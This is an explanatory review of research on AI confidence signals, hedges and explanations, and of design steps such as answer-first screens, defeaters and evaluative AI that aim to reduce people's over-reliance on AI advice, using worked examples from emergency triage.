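A developer can also ask a model the same question ten times. If it gives 1932 nine times, that answer is more likely to be right than if it gives five different years. But a model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it just as consistently. Asking models from different companies does not fully solve this, because they tend to fail on the same questions, as Luis Sánchez (2026) found in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*.

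The simplest way to show a model's uncertainty is to ask it how sure it is. Its reply is more generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence without learning how often those people are right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Extra reasoning can widen the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On logic problems, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's average gap was 34 percentage points before it worked out an answer and 47 points afterwards.

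### Calibration and discrimination

If a system says it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Sánchez tested six leading models on questions about invented financial documents and found a gap nearly this large for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The model almost always rated its confidence at 90 or more out of 100. Those ratings averaged about 98, but only about 82% of the answers were right. The real gap is probably smaller, because the marking program counted some correct answers as wrong due to their wording. The confidence ratings of Anthropic's Fable 5 matched its accuracy much more closely. Its ratings in the same range averaged about 94, and 95% of those answers were right when it had only the relevant documents, compared with 89% when it had to find them among others. Both companies have since released newer models, and *On the Pitfalls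 of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a training method that reduces overconfidence.

Well-calibrated confidence scores don't always help people decide which answers to check. A system that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence score of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but people can't use those scores to tell which answers are wrong. Researchers call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination. They often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published results for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time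 would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models with a score that depends on both qualities. The 200 multiple-choice questions included some that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Five models scored worse than someone who picks one of the four options at random and honestly reports 25% confidence. The best two did about as well as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

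### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong answer costs $10 and a check that always finds the error costs $1. If the chance of an error is p, skipping the check costs $10 × p on average, so the person should check whenever p exceeds 10%.

If a system is overconfident, she may skip checks she needs. If she believes the 90% marks in the earlier example, she expects to lose 1 per answer whether or not she checks, so she may not bother. But 30 of the 100 answers are wrong, so she would lose 300 by skipping every check and 100 by checking everything. GPT-5.6-sol's ratings would mislead her more clearly, because they imply a 2% chance of error, well below her threshold for checking, when the measured rate was about 18%.

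Good discrimination between right and wrong answers saves her work. Suppose the system reports 98% confidence in 50 of the answers, one of which is wrong, and 42% confidence in the other 50, 29 of which are wrong. If she checks only the low-confidence answers, her total is 60, with 50 for the checks and 10 for the error she misses.

Even a well-calibrated AI confidence score can mislead people in the cases where they most need it. Suppose software marks each of 100 lung nodules as 90% likely to be benign, and 90 of them are. A radiologist who knows the patients' histories is worried about 20 of the nodules, and only 12 of those are benign. For those 20, the correct figure is 60%. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a theory by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez that makes this point. If a person has information the AI lacks, the AI's confidence has to be accurate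 at each level of the person's own confidence, as well as on average.

### How people respond to hedges and scores

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For some of them, half of the AI's answers included a hedge, equally often when the answer was right as when it was wrong.

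| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% |
| Hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but" | 67.9% |
| Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" | 72.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges helped significantly. They didn't indicate which answers were wrong, so they must have worked by making people generally more cautious. That caution is useful when the AI is wrong half the time, but less useful when the AI is more accurate. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, hedging answers at random would help only if the AI were wrong more than about 26% of the time.

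Ordinary prose conveys little of a model's uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read explanations from three older models and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on discrimination, a measure of how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, while the readers' estimates scored about 0.6. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. When the researchers selected only responses whose hedging happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers judged the model's reliability better but did not answer the questions more accurately themselves.

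More recent studies have tried labels and graphics. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. People rated answers marked with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those marked with low confidence at 3.62. The marks included percentages of 85% and 30%. If people had taken these literally, the ratings should have differed far more.

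Interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest one reason. Some people read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One interviewee thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. But the experiment measured impressions of a screenshot, and people might pay more attention to a score if they had to act on the answer.

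In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 participants answered medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, an older model, which got half the questions wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the argument, and others saw uncertain words highlighted in red. None of the displays improved participants' accuracy, which was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one.

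The highlighted words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, perhaps because the unmarked words looked reliable. People who saw a score for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% among those who saw no scores. They may have felt that the steps had already been checked. The researchers adjusted the step scores to make them better calibrated but did not select answers whose scores were accurate, so the experiment shows the effect of realistic signals rather than ideal ones.

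People may learn more from seeing how often an AI is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, quiz teams played several rounds with AI helpers. When the helpers disagreed, the share of cases where teams picked the right answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0%.

### Why explanations can help or mislead

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice her lease requires. If the reply quotes the clause and gives its page number, she can check it in a few seconds. In the earlier example, cutting the cost of a check from 1 to 0.2 would make checking worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 2%. If the chatbot instead explains why landlords usually want two months' notice, checking the lease takes as long as it would without the explanation, but the answer sounds more likely to be right. If the explanation lowers her estimate of the chance of error from 15% to 5%, she will skip a check she would otherwise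 have made.

This would explain why results differ so much between kinds of explanation. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could verify made them rely less on wrong ones. Inconsistencies within an answer also alerted people to possible errors. But sources don't help people who don't open them, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim.

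Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate. They could have done much better by following the AI, which they knew had been right about 76% of the time. Explaining the AI's uncertainty may not help either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of why the AI was unsure, explanations of its verdict, and no explanation. People's confidence in their decisions was almost the same in all three groups.

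Giving reasons both for and against an answer is more promising. Palod and colleagues found that these "dual" explanations were the only kind that made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the groups in the study were small. An argument against the answer gives the reader a specific point to check, whereas showing only the reasoning that leads to the answer may just make the system look authoritative.

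Some users ignore explanations. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical prediction system that shows doctors a gallery of similar patients. The people who helped build the system loved this feature, but other users didn't use it or see its value.

### Agreeing with a decision but not with its reasons

Many requests for advice have no right answer to check against, and reasons then serve a different purpose. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied this experimentally in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas.

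One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a presentation. For someone who values caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because attending shows care. Another recommended it because attending would strengthen her reputation. The third recommended staying home because overextending herself would not be good for the friendship.

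People most often chose to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their values and their decision and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. This preference disappeared when they chose advisers for new tasks. They were also less willing to use any adviser the more control it would have. They chose no adviser 12% of the time when it would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act for them.

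The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some people may have favoured the option that their "opposing" adviser recommended. The experiment also measured only which adviser people wanted, not whether they decided better. Still, it suggests that people do not just want an AI to confirm their decision. Seeing the reasons for advice, unlike seeing a confidence score, lets someone reject advice that rests on values she does not share.

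### Ignored warnings and unusable signals

People may stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, because it gives them no reason to check one answer rather than another. The evidence is mixed. *PaperTrail* cites research in which simple, persistent disclaimers worked, while *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a randomised trial entitled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested more detailed warnings about health advice, but participants saw them only once, so it could not show whether people get used to them. A company may still be liable for its AI's errors even if people generally know that AI makes mistakes. Marai and colleagues report that a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI summaries, although Google argued that users knew not to trust them blindly.

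How likely an error must be to justify a check depends on the stakes. If taking a wrong drug dose would be 100 times as bad as the trouble of checking, the patient should check whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%, while a gardener asking about a houseplant might sensibly accept a much greater risk. A system could avoid constant hedging by warning people only above a set chance of error, but the same setting wouldn't suit both of them. If the system gives the chance of error as a number, each can apply their own threshold, provided they understand the number.

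Even an accurate signal of an AI's confidence may not help someone who cannot check its answer. When participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues rejected a model's answer, their own answers were right 33% of the time, while the model's were right 39% of the time. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study by Zhang and colleagues, where people followed confident recommendations more often but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people the AI's two most likely answers when its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's first choice was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance.

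The objection is weaker when the person can get more information elsewhere. A patient who cannot judge a chatbot's advice about a drug can ask a pharmacist, and a radiologist can order another scan. Suppose the pharmacist is always right, asking is a burden of 3 units, and a mistake does 10 units of harm. The patient should then ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 30%. Someone with no other source can still say "I don't know" if a wrong answer would be worse than none.

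### A test of whether the signal helps

Researchers could give three groups the same AI answers and let them check as many as they liked. One group would see accurate confidence scores, another would see the same scores shuffled at random among the answers, and the third would see no scores. If the shuffled scores helped as much as the accurate ones, the benefit would come from general caution, as it did with the hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

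Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, each error costs 10, and each check costs 1, as before. Checking everything and checking nothing would both cost 1,000. Now suppose the accurate scores flag 200 answers as doubtful, including 70 of the wrong ones. This is a discrimination score of about 0.78, well within the published range. Checking only those answers would cost 200 for the checks and 300 for the 30 missed errors, or 500 in total. The remedy would work if costs for people with accurate scores fell close to 500, costs for the other groups stayed near 1,000, and the difference lasted through several weeks of use. It would fail if people with accurate scores trusted the AI less but their costs stayed at about 1,000.

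## Whether added steps make people think for themselves

A confidence score can show people which answers to check, but people may still not check them. Some designers therefore add a step to the decision process. Researchers call this step a cognitive forcing function if it interrupts quick, intuitive judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors used such steps before AI, including checklists and rules that required them to exclude an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

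### What the user sees

Suppose a triage nurse in an emergency department decides how urgently each patient needs a doctor, from level 1 (immediately) to level 5 (can wait). A man arrives with stomach pain, and an AI system rates him at level 4. The nurse's screen could present this in several ways:

| Design | What the nurse sees, in order |
|---|---|
| Answer first | The man's details, then a box where she must enter her own level, then the AI's level and a chance to change hers |
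| Forced wait | His details, then a message that the AI is working, then its level after 30 seconds |
| Advice on request | His details and a button, then the AI's level if she clicks |
| Reflection machine | His details and the AI's level, then questions she must answer before confirming, such as "What else could cause this pain?" |
| Defeater | His details and the AI's level, together with a warning that his fast heart rate fits level 2 better |
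| Evaluative AI | His details and the plausible levels, then the evidence for and against whichever level she selects, with no recommendation |

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend reflection machines and defeaters as remedies for strong automation bias. They think people are less likely to defer to a reflection machine's questions than to a recommendation, because a question can't be right or wrong. But questions still direct attention, so if the machine asks only about the man's stomach, the nurse may not think about his heart.

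Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, who proposed defeaters, distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the data, such as the man's blood pressure reading being three hours old. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, as the warning about his heart rate does. The system can produce either kind only if it has the relevant information, so it can't alert the nurse to the pain in his left arm if nobody recorded it. Jovchevski and colleagues also warn that too many defeaters could overload the nurse or teach her to ignore them. Their case for both tools is conceptual, and they tested neither.

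Miller (2023) proposed evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* and explained it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that a system that delays its recommendation is still like Bluster, only with a pause before speaking.

Miller's example is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven, and the doctor chooses one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against. This design suits the way good diagnosticians seem to work. In a study Miller cites, the trainee anaesthetists who made the best decisions quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence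 against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better.

### The founding experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested making people answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or request it. They showed 199 American adults pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Participants chose the ingredient to remove and then its replacement, each from about ten options.

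A simulated AI recommended replacements and estimated how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste to the original. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and recommended removing something else. Each person tried two designs, with 12 scored questions for each. Some designs added a forcing step, some showed the advice and explanation at once, and one had no AI.

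| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole replacement right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got the whole replacement right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

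When people chose what to remove, the forcing steps cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%. For the whole replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. When the AI was wrong, people who used it with a forcing step still did much worse than people with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

The steps also did not improve overall accuracy. The table's figures imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing step. That gap may be due to chance, but if it is real, rejecting good advice offset most of the accuracy people gained by rejecting bad advice.

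Users found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Some of this correlation may come from differences between people, because someone who trusts the AI more will probably follow it more under any design. On average, users were only slightly less keen to use the forcing designs (3.62 out of 5, versus 3.78 for immediate advice), and the difference was not significant.

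Buçinca and colleagues also found that the steps mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. Over-reliance in choosing which ingredient to remove fell from 77% to 57% in this group and from 50% to 37% among the others, where the drop was not statistically significant. But when the AI was wrong, the share who removed the right ingredient rose by 21 percentage points in the first group and 17 in the second, so the difference in benefit may be small. The people who enjoy thinking hard were also the ones who liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice.

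### Answering before seeing the advice

Later experiments give mixed support to having people answer before they consult the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some used it from the start. The others answered alone, pasted their answers into the chat, and received a comparison of their reasoning with the AI's before giving a final answer.

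Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored 75% at first and 82% after seeing it. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%. The three-point difference could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the second group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. They also took about a minute less per case, though that could be chance too.

GPT-4 alone scored 87% according to the paper's results and 90% according to its abstract. With advice that accurate, answering first could have protected the doctors from few errors. Judging from the transcripts, the doctors' answers also seem to have influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. A better design would hide the doctor's answer from the AI until both had committed to an answer.

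People can also abandon a right answer after giving it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' unaided answers with the final answers they gave after seeing a language model's. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but physicians who had been right gave up their answer about 35% of the time when the model was wrong. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite studies of the opposite mistake, in which radiologists who answered first made too little use of advice from a more accurate AI.

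### Questions, and evidence without a recommendation

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether questions help people review a language model's work. Their 214 participants saw GPT-4o's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, one group identified the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

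The paper concludes that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But the people who answered them over-relied significantly less than only one other group, those who considered changes to the plan. No group differed significantly in over-reliance from the people who answered no questions. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers found that the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions, which contradicts their unadjusted results. People rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, although doing both did not clearly improve their judgement.

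Le and colleagues ran the first controlled test of evaluative AI. Participants judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels, with no recommendation.

The system measured how far each feature of the house supported each price, using a quantity called the weight of evidence:

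weight = log (how common the feature is among houses at that price ÷ how common it is among other houses).

For example, suppose 60% of high-priced houses are new, compared with 20% of the others. Being new then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. If 10% of high-priced houses and 40% of the others lack air conditioning, its absence has a weight of log 0.25, or about −1.4. For a new house without air conditioning, the weights add up to about −0.3, which is slight evidence against a high price. Adding the weights assumes that the features are independent given the price, so the total will be misleading if new houses usually have air conditioning.

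People who saw the evidence for every price made more accurate judgements than the other two groups. They also over-relied on the AI less than those who saw a recommendation, but rejected good advice slightly more often. But they focused more on the AI's evidence than on their own knowledge of houses, so they may have thought harder about what the AI showed them without becoming more independent of it. They could also have worked out the hidden recommendation by adding up the weights.

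Listing several options without the evidence against each may do harm. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while step-by-step reasoning produced the best results.

### Friction on every case or only on some

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a milder version of this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing three other language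 models' confidence in its recommendation for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light directed attention to doubtful cases but did not force anyone to stop and think, and the trial could not separate its effect from that of the benchmark figure.

An invented example from the triage nurse's work illustrates what a selective step might save. Suppose she sees 1,000 patients, and the AI rates 50 of them as less urgent than they are and the other 950 correctly. Without an added step, she catches 30% of the AI's errors and needlessly raises the urgency of 1% of the patients it rated correctly. If she enters her own rating first, which takes an extra minute per patient, she catches 60% of the errors but needlessly raises 2% of the correct ratings. The hospital could require this step for everyone, or only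 for 200 patients whom the software flags because its rating is uncertain or because a mistake would be especially dangerous. Suppose those 200 include 30 of the 50 errors.

| | Extra minutes | Errors caught | Correct ratings needlessly raised | Minutes per additional error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added step | 0 | 15 | about 10 | – |
| Step for every patient | 1,000 | 30 | 19 | 67 |
| Step for flagged patients | 200 | 24 | about 11 | 22 |

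With the selective step, the nurse catches nine of the 15 additional errors in a fifth of the time. She may even catch more errors than with the universal step if she gets used to a step that comes with every patient. If her catch rate under the universal step falls from 60% to below 48%, she catches fewer than the 24 errors she would catch with the selective step.

This benefit depends on accurate flags. If the software flagged patients at random, the 200 would include only about ten errors, and the step would catch three more of them. The nurse might also take a missing flag to mean there is no error. If she then caught only 10% of the errors among unflagged patients, the total caught would fall from 24 to 20.

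As with confidence scores, the stakes matter as well as the chance of error. For patients with a 2% chance of a wrong rating, the step catches an additional 0.6 errors per 100 patients, so catching each one takes about 167 minutes of the nurse's time. That is worthwhile if the error would leave a man with a heart attack in the waiting room, but probably not if it would delay treatment for a sprained ankle.

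### Fixed points and artificial disagreement

With selective friction, software determines where a person has to think. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) proposes that designers instead set "non-delegable junctures" in advance. These are stages of a procedure that a person must carry out however capable the AI becomes. In the paper's example, researchers use AI to help sort passages from texts or interviews into categories. People must decide which concepts are relevant, accept or reject each category the AI proposes, and discuss the finished categories with colleagues or the people concerned. The software cannot apply the categories until someone has recorded that discussion.

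They reason that the standards for these stages are themselves human judgements, so a stage the AI carried out would no longer meet its own standard. The argument is plausible for deciding what a study is about, but harder to apply to triage, where hospitals can compare a rating with what later happened to the patient. Although the software can require a human decision, it can't ensure that anyone thought about it. Lehle and Kaesmayr say they have not tested how their design affects people's work.

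In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose "scaffolded cognitive friction", in which several AI systems, one acting as a devil's advocate, give the user conflicting arguments and the user has to settle the dispute. For the man with stomach pain, one system might argue for level 4 and another for level 2, each citing his symptoms. Xu and colleagues want the systems to be different enough to disagree for real reasons, because similar models may only appear to disagree. They support the idea with research on how dissent affects human groups, but they have not tested their design on users. A nurse who can't tell which argument is better might choose the one that sounds more confident.

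### Costs and the charge of paternalism

Friction slows decisions. An extra minute per patient would lengthen the queue, and in an emergency the delay could do more harm than the errors that friction prevents. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that their tools need at least a little time, and suggest placing reflection at stages where people have time, such as the planning of a military mission. Miller likewise recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently. These recommendations suggest that friction is mostly unsuitable in the middle of a busy shift, except on a small number of cases.

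People may also start completing the step without thinking. A nurse who must write a reason for every rating may soon write "stable" each time. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a language model could vary its questions and respond to the content of her answers, but they admit that over months she and the model might adapt to each other until the questions become superficial.

Friction can also make people reject good advice. For example, the universal step leads the nurse to raise about nine more ratings that were already correct. Defenders can answer that a missed emergency is far worse than an unnecessary early examination, but that argument doesn't apply where the two mistakes do similar harm.

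Companies have a commercial reason to leave out steps that make users think for themselves, since a user who dislikes a chatbot's questions can switch to one that answers at once. Xu and colleagues used software to classify 1,223 papers on how people interact with AI, and found that 67.3% of those from early 2026 favoured making interaction easier. This figure describes researchers' priorities rather than products, but it suggests that few researchers are working against the commercial trend. A hospital can require such steps when it buys software, and has reason to because it bears some of the consequences of wrong decisions, but nobody sets such a requirement for a person using a chatbot at home.

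Added steps can be paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their own good. Suppose a woman has used a chatbot to plan her dinners for months and has decided that its suggestions are good enough. If its designers then make her write her own menu before seeing its suggestions, they treat her considered choice as a failure to think. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter steps might suit people who get less enjoyment from thinking. That would go further, by giving some adults more work because of their personality.

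The objection is much weaker against the hospital, which adds the step to protect patients. But even a hospital could demand good results without dictating how its staff think. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made fewer errors of commission and omission when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Chatbot users also became more selective when they were paid and given feedback.

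For private users, a developer could make the step optional. Someone who knows that she accepts any AI suggestion late at night could switch it on, and the step would then carry out her choice instead of overriding it. But the people who need it most may never switch it on.

Miller argues that evaluative AI gives people more control because they choose which options to examine. But it also withholds a recommendation, which some people want. At one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, an adviser who recommends an option, to Prudence, who gives feedback on the person's own ideas. People who attend a talk on decision support may not represent those who want a quick answer, though. A designer could satisfy both groups by showing the evidence first and offering the recommendation on request.

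### The missing field evidence

These experiments used written cases or artificial tasks, and most lasted an hour or less. They can't show whether a step still works after a nurse has completed it 5,000 times, or whether staff find ways around it. Researchers could randomly assign emergency departments to use no added step, a step for every patient or a step for flagged patients, then spend a year recording waiting times, the nurses' first and final ratings, and what later happened to the patients.

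The trial would have to be large. If the AI misjudged 5% of patients, about 840 patients per group would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 60% in the share of its errors that nurses catch. Detecting a fall from 60% to 48% as nurses got used to the step would take at least 5,400 per group.

An added step could improve the nurses' ratings by making them generally more suspicious of the AI, and nurses may take longer to decide because they are confused, so neither better ratings nor slower decisions would show that they were thinking for themselves. Xu and colleagues suggest using eye movements, pupil size and brain activity to distinguish effort from confusion. A simpler test would be to have the nurses rate some recorded cases without AI at the start and end of the year. If the step had kept them reasoning, as withholding answers seemed to do for the Turkish mathematics students, they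 should do better on those cases than nurses who had worked without the step.
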